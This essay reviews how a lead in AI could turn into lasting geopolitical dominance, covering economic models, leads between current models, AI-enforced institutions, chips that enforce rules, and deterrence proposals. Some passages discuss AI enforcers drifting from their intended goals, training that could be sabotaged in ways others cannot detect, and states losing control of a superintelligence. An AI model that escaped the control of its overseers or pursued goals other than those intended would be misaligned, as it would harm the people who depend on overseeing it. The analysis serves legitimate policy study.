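No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries. A sudden end to trade would hurt everyone, but if it cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader might only have to threaten to end trade to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead, or it could separate its economy gradually.

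Davidson takes copying more seriously as an objection. Followers don't have to make every discovery themselves, which helps explain why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. He writes that OpenAI's mere announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI system can train their own models on its output, and engineers can copy a robot by taking it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose factories and workers AI can make far more productive. The new robots would then be built in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales and risk losing the business to Chinese companies.

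He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop copying. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, if obedient AI systems ran the government and the economy on the group's behalf. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports and leave authoritarian countries behind.

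A coalition that left others behind could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer terms under which nobody gets left behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

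Even a leader that prevented copying would eventually run short of things to invent. Its growth would slow, and the others would catch up. In the example with two economies, the follower would reach the same limit three years after the leader. But Davidson argues that the leader could use its temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet. Most of the sun's energy is unclaimed, since only about a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and would then stay ahead after everyone had the same technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent could take more than its share, since the others would anticipate the attempt.

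### Can imitators keep up with machines?

One reply to the objection about copying is that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, while a leader with very capable AI might advance far faster. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster and a rival needed a year to copy a new machine, the leader would have made a century of ordinary progress by the time the copy was ready. Leaks would also be rarer, because few people would know how the leader's technology worked. On this reasoning, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between the armed forces of 1950 and those of 2000.

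But this assumes that the rival has no comparable AI of its own. If its AI also made its engineers a hundred times as fast, they would copy the machine in under four days, during which the leader would gain a single year of ordinary progress. If it made them twenty times as fast, copying would take about eighteen days and the leader would gain five years. The rival's lag, in years of ordinary progress, is roughly

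lag = (time needed to copy at human speed) × (leader's speed ÷ rival's speed)

A leader that sold its best AI abroad would therefore help others imitate it faster, but keeping that AI at home to protect the lead would mean giving up a great deal of money and the use of other countries' factories.

Physical production might also hold the leader back. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and replacing it could take months even for a leader with superhuman engineers. If the runner-up in AI were only six months behind, ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait for the runner-up to catch up. The length of the lead depends on how quickly the leader could build factories and robots that make more factories and robots. Six months would multiply them by 64 if they doubled every month, but would add only about 40 per cent if they doubled every year.

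Davidson uses similar arithmetic to ask whether one company could outgrow the world. He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, as he estimates it would just after AI matches human abilities, it would have less than $2 trillion over the same period. He has since added that the company might by then have much better than human-level AI, which makes fast doubling more plausible. He considers the scenario unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

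### Conditions for a lasting lead

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the basis for his newsletter article, Sytsma works out when a lead would shrink and when it would grow. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in a useful amount of time.

His model has a leader and a follower. It tracks the gap in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*z*) and in their computing hardware (*h*). The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. The leader gets a head start of between three months and two years, which then fades. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps afterwards change at the rates

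dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself as the follower catches up. At λx = −0.14, for instance, the quality gap would halve in about five years. β measures how much wider use improves the AI, because developers learn from it, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead dies away if

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows without limit, even though the follower copies as fast as before.

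The lead also grows if λx is positive, which would happen if better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster than rivals could copy it. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

If chips are scarce, a country can use only as much AI as its hardware can run, which slows the leader at first. But the leader has more income to spend on hardware, more hardware lets it use more AI, and wider use improves the AI. If that loop is strong enough, scarcity protects the lead, because the follower can't afford to keep up.

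Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the lead faded in 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to do that. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

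An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Most of the others reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the loop between use and quality alone. According to the newsletter article, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs took only three years.

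These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they aren't probabilities. He picked λx at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five runs in eight had a positive value, which always makes the lead grow in his model. He says that the upper limit has no historical precedent. To get it, he assumed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress would matter to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. People who expect rapid copying would dispute that last figure. The calculation also seems to give the speed at which the gap widens, whereas λx has to be multiplied by the existing gap to give that speed. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

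The conditions are more useful than the percentages because they show which facts the disagreement depends on. They also suggest what a follower might do. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich and then restricted its access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier generally worked better, so a follower has a reason to move against the leader while the gap is still small and it is unclear what the gap means.

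The model leaves out alliances and other countries. It assumes that AI can replace human workers entirely, that AI does what its operators want, and that copying doesn't get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, the gap might settle at a very large but limited size. He doesn't claim that a richer country could compel a poorer one.

### How large are today's leads?

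Measured leads among current AI systems are a few months long. One common comparison is between closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, and open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and is produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025.

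Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier. In August the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the lag in cyber abilities was four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on an Epoch test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

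These lags depend heavily on the method. Researchers take a new open model's score and find the date on which a closed model first reached it (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading closed models have been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on public and private tests and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost half, though its data are imperfect.

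Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Its figures run only to about the end of 2025. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which puts the difference between the scores of the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. Both figures can be right, since a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

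A lag that stays at a few months doesn't necessarily mean that rivals can keep up. The follower in the table of two economies stayed exactly three years behind while falling far behind in output. To tell whether rivals are keeping up, we would need to know whether progress is speeding up, and whether the gap in use and hardware is growing along with the gap in time. The lags also cover only released models, in a period when the leading companies sell access to their models worldwide. A leader trying to preserve its lead would sell less access and reveal less about its models.

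Hardware is far less evenly spread than model quality. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, writes that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives the United States about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent as of May 2025, measured by the performance of clusters of AI chips. The two sources measure different things, so the differences between their figures don't show a trend. Both sets of figures suggest that, if Sytsma's reinvestment loop is real, a lasting American lead would be easiest to see in hardware.

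Kahl nevertheless doubts that either country will win outright. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep the best models and most of the computing power, while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks the US made this more likely when it decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Segal also describes the AI world as bipolar, but adds that if AI systems learned to improve themselves quickly, countries such as India, Japan and South Korea might never catch up with the leaders.

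If Kahl is right, neither the United States nor China could dictate a general settlement. They would have to bargain, each with strengths in different fields, and a third country that disliked one side's terms could buy its AI from the other.

### Months, decades or no end

A lead of a few months would hardly give the leader time to build a settlement. The Allies needed more than a year in 1944 and 1945, even though they postponed some decisions. A rival that expected to catch up within a year could drag out the talks, or sign and prepare to break the agreement. The leader could still do things that are hard to undo, such as destroying a rival's weapons or moving a border. But even if its AI made fifty years of technical progress in six months, voters, judges and officials would have only six months to get used to the new terms.

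A lead of several decades would be longer than the American atomic monopoly or the period of clear American preponderance after 1991. People would have time to grow up under the terms, as a generation of Poles did in formerly German towns. The longer the lead, the less likely it seems that every term would end with it. But terms made when the leader was a hundred times as rich as its rivals would fit the balance of power very badly once those rivals recovered, and Werner's and Powell's work suggests that countries try to reopen a settlement when that happens.

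If the lead never ended, no rival would ever catch up and free anyone from the terms. In Davidson's scenario, the most important term could be who may take resources in space. A leader that set this term in its own favour, and acted on it in time, could then stay ahead of its rivals without better technology.

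## Could terms set by a dominant power go on holding without it?

An AI leader's terms could outlast its lead, although the four-line argument concludes that they would persist only through the leader's supremacy. Belgium kept Napoleon's civil code after he fell from power, and other countries might likewise come to value an AI leader's institutions and maintain them themselves. The leader might also hand enforcement to AI systems that kept working after its own power had faded. Its supremacy might also never end, in which case the argument would be correct but would set no limit on how long the terms lasted.

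### Institutions that others want to keep

A country that wins a major war is often stronger than it will ever be again. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry studies how such winners used their power after 1815, 1919, 1945 and the Cold War. He argues that the order they can build depends on how well they can restrain themselves and make commitments. A winner could exploit its advantage in each dispute until the advantage was gone, or it could give some of it up in return for rules that would still suit it when it was weaker. Under the second approach, it would give other countries a say in joint institutions, and they would work within those institutions instead of resisting.

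Rules set by a dominant power can gain other supporters. Governments write them into domestic law and companies invest on the assumption that they will stay, so replacing them gets harder every year. By the time the power declines, even countries that would once have written different rules may prefer to keep these.

Ikenberry expects a large gap in power to help the leading state found a lasting order. A far stronger leader has more to offer by holding back, and weaker countries have more reason to want protection against being dominated or abandoned. He also thinks democracies are better than other states at reassuring their partners. On this reasoning, a democracy with a commanding lead in AI would be unusually well placed to found such an order.

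In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's account of why winners restrain themselves, but doubts that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the WTO explain what Ikenberry says they do. An institution doesn't bind a leader strong enough to ignore it, and a weaker leader may be restrained by the strength of other countries instead. The end of Bretton Woods and of the WTO's appeals system fit this objection. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry compared his argument with later events, including the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

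An institution may be able to outlive its founder's power even if it can't restrain its founder. After the United States disabled the WTO's appeals system, for instance, some other members kept one going among themselves.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains why followers might keep cooperating after a dominant power declines. Many scholars then believed that countries would cooperate on trade and money only while one dominant state made them, so the relative decline of the United States seemed to threaten the whole system. Keohane came to a different view after hearing the economist Charles Kindleberger talk about transaction costs, the trouble and expense of making deals and checking that others keep them. He reasoned that countries have plenty of deals worth making, and that institutions are useful whether or not any country is dominant because they make those deals easier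 to reach and monitor.

An invented example shows how monitoring can replace a dominant enforcer. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year from a trade agreement. A country that cheats gains 5 a year until the other finds out. After that the agreement collapses, and each gets 1 a year. Let δ be how much a government values next year's gains compared with this year's. If cheating comes to light after one year, keeping the agreement pays as long as

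3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which works out as δ ≥ 0.5. If cheating takes two years to discover, δ has to be at least 0.71. An institution that merely collected honest statistics could therefore let less patient governments cooperate, with no dominant state to punish cheats.

Keeping an institution is also easier than founding one. Suppose an institution costs 100 to set up and then brings its members a net gain of 8 a year for ten years. They wouldn't set it up themselves, but they would keep it if a dominant state had already paid. An AI leader might pay for a worldwide system for testing dangerous AI models, which other countries would then have reason to maintain.

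The main objection is that the countries Keohane studied never lost their leader completely. In 1984 the United States still had the world's largest economy and protected most of them against the Soviet Union. His argument also assumes that nobody can win for good by cheating once. If a year of cheating on an AI agreement could bring a decisive advantage, later losses wouldn't deter even a patient party. Realist critics, who stress competition between states, add that governments may reject a deal that benefits everyone if it benefits a rival most.

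This route would preserve some of the terms but not the leader's dominance. The terms would have to benefit other countries without the leader's help, and the lead would have to last long enough for people to build their plans around them. A procedure for settling disputes might survive, but a rule that only the leader wants, such as one reserving the best chips for the leader, almost certainly wouldn't. Members could still drop the surviving terms once they stopped being useful. The same process seems to have made peace last where victors installed democracies.

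### An enforcer that doesn't grow old

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible, with enough investment, to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, to ban certain weapons or to protect one religion. They don't claim that anyone would choose to build such institutions.

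Past rulers have also wanted their terms to outlast them. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one and put up monuments meant to last forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people pulled down many of the monuments. Human institutions depend on people who have their own aims and eventually die, but AI systems enforcing a settlement might not have either weakness.

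| Why human institutions change | What an AI institution could do | What might still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founders die and their successors disagree | Keep copies of the original system, which doesn't age | Every copy could contain the same mistake |
| Officials have their own aims | Replace them with AI systems trained to pursue the institution's goal | Training might not produce the intended goal |
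| Later generations reinterpret the rules | Restart the original system and ask it about the new case | It would have to learn about a changed world, which might change its judgement |
| Enemies or disasters destroy the institution | Store copies in many places | A software attack might reach all of them |
| New technology favours different values | Limit research | Growth would suffer, and somebody would have to watch the researchers |

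The philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power's terms could go on holding without it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It builds its police and military machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reloads the original to check that the working systems still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

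Voting among copies also protects against random drift. If each of eleven copies has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a corrupted judgement, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is corrupted is less than one in two billion. But the copies start out identical, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving each copy a different summary of the case and having less informed copies question the better informed ones. An institution that was still worried could avoid dangerous questions altogether, even if that meant halting philosophy or technology.

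They consider lossless storage and protection against outsiders the solid parts of their argument. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the right goals, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. The problem would be easier for a dominant institution, which could use AI systems no smarter than people. It could also use slow and expensive methods, since it could forbid faster and less reliable competitors.

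It is unclear how much it matters that machines don't die. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only about four more years. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for reasons other than ageing, and an AI enforcer would help them mainly by supplying soldiers and police who never changed sides.

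Enforcement would also need surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman calculate that in 2022, eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, assigning one AI watcher to every person on Earth around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, some seven times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7 per cent of that output. Their figures suggest such a fall could take from about a decade to a few decades. They expect much less surveillance would be enough, because an institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

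This argument still depends on dominance, because it starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to keep it. If the leading country later declined while its machines still controlled the weapons, the terms would outlast the country's supremacy but would then depend on the machines' supremacy. We would have to ask whether the terms could hold without the machines. Locking in the terms might not keep the original ruler in power, because an enforcer loyal to a constitution could restrain the people who wrote it.

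### How an enforcer could make a promise believable

An AI enforcer might also make a dominant party's promises credible. In the bargaining example, B couldn't trust A to keep to a share of 0.65 while A was dominant. If both handed their weapons to an enforcer that neither could override, that share could hold during and after A's dominance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that rivals could design AI systems to embody a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it.

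Some writers on AI safety expect deals like this to end military competition altogether. People inside a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them, and the American states created an enforcer over themselves by giving a federal government control of military force. Rival great powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted. They might accept an AI system more readily than any human institution, because it could follow fixed rules indefinitely and examine each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. Once a few limited agreements worked, governments might prefer to settle everything permanently, since nobody would want to leave the balance of power open to a later challenge.

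One objection is that faster AI progress would raise the stakes before it made agreement easier. A government afraid of losing everything within months might attack while engineers were still building the enforcer. The plan also fails for governments that want their rivals to suffer, since they wouldn't see a rival's losses as a reason to avoid war.

Even willing governments would have a lot to check. Inspecting the numbers that make up an AI model doesn't show how it will behave, and one side might have sabotaged the training in a way the other couldn't detect. Governments would also have to verify the methods they used for checking. Supporters of these deals reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because each side only has to prefer the remaining doubt to a war. That is true, but doubt is much harder to accept about an enforcer that controls every serious weapon than about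 an ordinary arms treaty.

### Rules built into chips

A more modest version would control the hardware that runs AI rather than weapons. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with a secure second processor that could let outsiders verify what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden computations. The idea is still a proposal, and they call parts of it speculative.

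Under a ruleset agreement, every chip would enforce common rules by itself, for example by refusing to train a large model that hadn't passed safety tests. Major states or groups of states, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers, would each hold a cryptographic key. The chips would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old one. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority of them could extend the current set.

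An approver that lost its AI lead would still have its key, so it could go on blocking changes to the rules, much as France and Britain have kept their vetoes at the United Nations. The terms would then outlast the leader's dominance by consent, and the chips would make the approval requirement hard to ignore.

Other countries would first have to believe that the chips contained no hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could develop the design together and justify each choice, or put two processors on each chip, one from each bloc, that must agree before it runs. Inspectors from several countries would watch the factories and take random chips apart. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. Governments would also need registers of chip factories and data centres, and intelligence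 agencies would keep looking for secret ones.

If the terms were enforced through an extra processor on each chip, any country able to make its own advanced chips could leave gradually by producing them without that processor. No country currently has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. But building one is also among the most likely ways for a rival to catch up, so the leader's hold on the rules might fail at about the same time as its lead.

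The rules could also bind one side and not the other. Suppose one approver found a way to break the protection on its own chips, then refused to sign any update that would fix the flaw. The old rules would still restrict its rivals' chips. Enforcement would then make that approver stronger than it could have become without an agreement, and Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make rulesets unacceptable to major states. They tend to favour agreements in which the chips only report what they have done. Each side could abandon such an agreement within days, but for the same reason a cheat would gain less of a head start.

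Their simple model shows when two equal rivals would keep an agreement. Call the value of keeping it 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, d the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both, and q the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

The table shows how large q can be before breaking the agreement pays.

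| Value of winning (W) | 10 per cent chance of catastrophe | 30 per cent chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 56 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 3 | 37 per cent | 48 per cent |

Aarne and Petrie think a W of 1.5 or less and a d of 10 per cent or more are reasonable, and conclude that such agreements could be stable. That conclusion depends heavily on W. Among equals, the side that moves first should have at least an even chance of winning, so neither agreement in the bottom row could hold, even if inspectors detected all cheating immediately. Aarne and Petrie note that W would be between 2 and 10 if governments valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had.

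The model doesn't cover a settlement in which one side is already far ahead. If the leader had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent, it would keep its word only if it valued winning less than about 1.17 times as much as the existing arrangement. A very dominant leader would therefore keep its word only if it were already nearly satisfied or unable to break the rules.

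### Bad terms that nobody can repeal

The features that would make an AI enforcer reliable would also make its mistakes hard to correct. The United States Constitution, which James Madison helped write, stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amending that clause until then. Slavery itself ended only after a civil war. Madison owned slaves, so a court that could have kept consulting him after his death might have gone on getting answers that later Americans found abhorrent.

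Human enforcement has sometimes failed in useful ways. Soldiers refuse to fire, officials ignore violations, and judges reinterpret old texts. A government that relied on obedient AI systems would lose this flexibility. Its enforcement would be only as good as the systems' instructions, which the people with the most power at the time of the agreement would write. If the systems obeyed political leaders personally, a few leaders could divide up the world at everyone else's expense and use AI to enforce the deal.

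Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Similarly, the chips that Aarne and Petrie describe might always allow small computations, as a kind of bill of rights, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to be hard to build at first. These safeguards would help only if the founders wanted them, because a founder who didn't could use nearly the same technology without them.

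A right to vote might not help if the founder could design the voters. MacAskill expects that most of the minds people create after AGI will be artificial, with preferences that their makers select, and that parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support the regime. The terms would easily pass the withdrawal question, since everyone would want to keep them even if the dictator vanished. Acceptance is a good sign in Alsace because the people living there could have gone on wanting something else. It would be a much weaker sign if the author of the terms had also designed the people who accepted them.

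### Supremacy without an end

Under Bostrom's singleton, terms would last only as long as the ruler's supremacy, as the four-line argument concludes, but that supremacy would have no natural end. Past rulers faced foreign enemies, rebellious subjects, old age and new inventions. MacAskill argues that AI could remove all four threats. A world government would have no foreign rivals, obedient machines could suppress rebellion, and rulers might live indefinitely. Technology would stop upsetting the political order once people had discovered nearly everything.

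A ruler wouldn't need all this from the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders could at first expect to keep power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls the point at which this process can continue indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity". Since the first steps would look like ordinary attempts to stay in office, the point of no return might come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

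To rule permanently, leaders need their risk of losing power to keep falling, even if it starts low. Suppose they had a 90 per cent chance of staying in power through each period, with the first period lasting ten years and each later one twice as long as the one before. Ten periods would cover 10,230 years, but the chance of staying in power through them all would be only about 35 per cent, and it would keep falling after that. If the risk also halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of staying in power for ever would be about 81 per cent.

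Splits within the ruling group are one reason the risk might stop falling. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copies his own mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of a human mind might conflict because each would care about its own happiness, so a government of Stalins might not stay united. Purpose-built AI systems that pursued only the institution's goal would avoid this problem, if people knew how to build them.

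Permanent power would lock in the ruler, but not necessarily the terms, since a dictator could still change his mind. MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether particular values persist than whether a particular person or regime does. A permanent ruler might deliberately fix his own values, for example by altering his mind so that no evidence could change his religious beliefs, and then both the ruler and the terms would be locked in. Values can also last without a permanent ruler. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might have a permanent influence if the United States built the first superintelligence and then wrote liberal principles into AI-enforced institutions.

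MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking control. This is a personal estimate that depends on AGI arriving and transforming technology quickly. The strongest objection is that almost nothing in politics has ever lasted so long. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. A long history of change therefore doesn't rule out a stable end, but a roulette wheel slows down because of friction, and it is disputed whether AI would have the same effect on politics.

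Some terms set under dominance might last without a permanent ruler because nobody could overturn them. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking one, whoever settled it could keep it, and the original division of space might last indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach. A leader could therefore make the division during a fairly short period of supremacy. Afterwards, each owner would defend its own share, and the former leader might hold only one share among many. The division would last only if defence stayed easier than attack through every later invention. On Earth, defence has never kept that advantage for long, and even castles eventually became vulnerable to new weapons.

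## Is it better to agree terms before anyone is far ahead?

A dominant AI power would struggle to convince others that it would keep its terms, because nobody could stop it from breaking them. Governments could instead try to settle the main terms now, while the leading developers are months apart. Writers on AI disagree about whether they should. Some want the United States to get far ahead before it offers anyone terms. Others want to prevent any country from getting that far ahead, by threatening its AI projects or by agreeing not to race.

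### Winning first

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he doesn't think an early treaty could hold. He predicts that superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, and if a lead of a few months might decide everything, each side would be too tempted to break out of the treaty. He wants the United States and its allies to build a comfortable lead and offer China a deal once it is clear that they will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

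Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, holds a milder version of this view. In *2028*, published in May 2026, it urges the American government to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. It thinks these measures could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

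The best argument for this view is that a close race makes everyone careless, because companies have reason to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate them. A country with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time to be more careful. A long lead may also be achievable. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back.

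It is unclear when the leader should settle. Anthropic describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. A leader whose position is improving can expect better terms next year, and once its lead starts to shrink, its rivals have a reason to wait instead. A government that expects an offer only after it has lost also has a motive to attack first, as Fearon's and Powell's work on shifting power suggests. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer partly to prevent a last-minute attack, but it would rest largely on a dominant power's promise of restraint. So did the Baruch Plan, which Stalin rejected.

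Some people who want to pause AI development would also wait until one actor is far ahead of the rest. Rivals who agreed to pause would have to check on one another, whereas an actor with no rivals could just stop. But that actor would first have to get far ahead, which would involve many of the risks that a pause is supposed to avoid, and nobody could then make it stop if it changed its mind.

### Keeping everyone within reach

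Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that no state achieve dominance through AI. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear deterrence doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival using AI to make a bid for dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It would do so because the rival might lose control of a very capable AI system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate to everyone else. Since every state would expect sabotage, none would make the bid.

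Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep those relations stable, they suggest that governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some outside scrutiny of what happens inside the data centres.

If this worked, great powers would still need one another's consent. Each could do the others serious harm, so none could safely impose terms on the matters the others cared about most. The first two premises of the four-line argument would then apply to a settlement about AI as well as to the terms of 1945. Countries that could not threaten anyone's data centres would gain much less, and great powers might make deals about them without including them, as the Allies did with Poland.

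One difficulty is deciding what counts as a bid for dominance. A government can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and a company may train a dangerous model in the same buildings as a harmless one. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether one of them was making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" that technical fixes alone can't solve.

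The threat also has to be believable. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but under MAIM a state would strike first. It might not be able to show anyone its evidence, and the country it attacked might respond with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

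A supporter of MAIM could answer that the threat doesn't have to be certain. A government that saw a one-in-three chance of losing a very expensive project, and perhaps starting a war, might well slow down. That is reasonable, but the threat works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. Governments would therefore have a strong incentive to hide or protect them, and the first to succeed would be free of the threat. MAIM is also poorly suited to a lead that grows through ordinary investment and trade, because a country that was just getting richer might never do anything that looked like a bid for dominance.

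### Calling off the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the assumptions of people who want to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require the technology to arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

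On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. The rivals might not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could hardly be sure of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the prospect of such attacks would prevent a race, while Katzke and Futerman treat it as one of the risks of racing.

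A country that avoided war could still lose control of its superintelligence. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the state kept control, the people in charge of the system would have more power than democratic checks could contain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The invented scores below, where higher is better, show the difference.

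| What the two governments do | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
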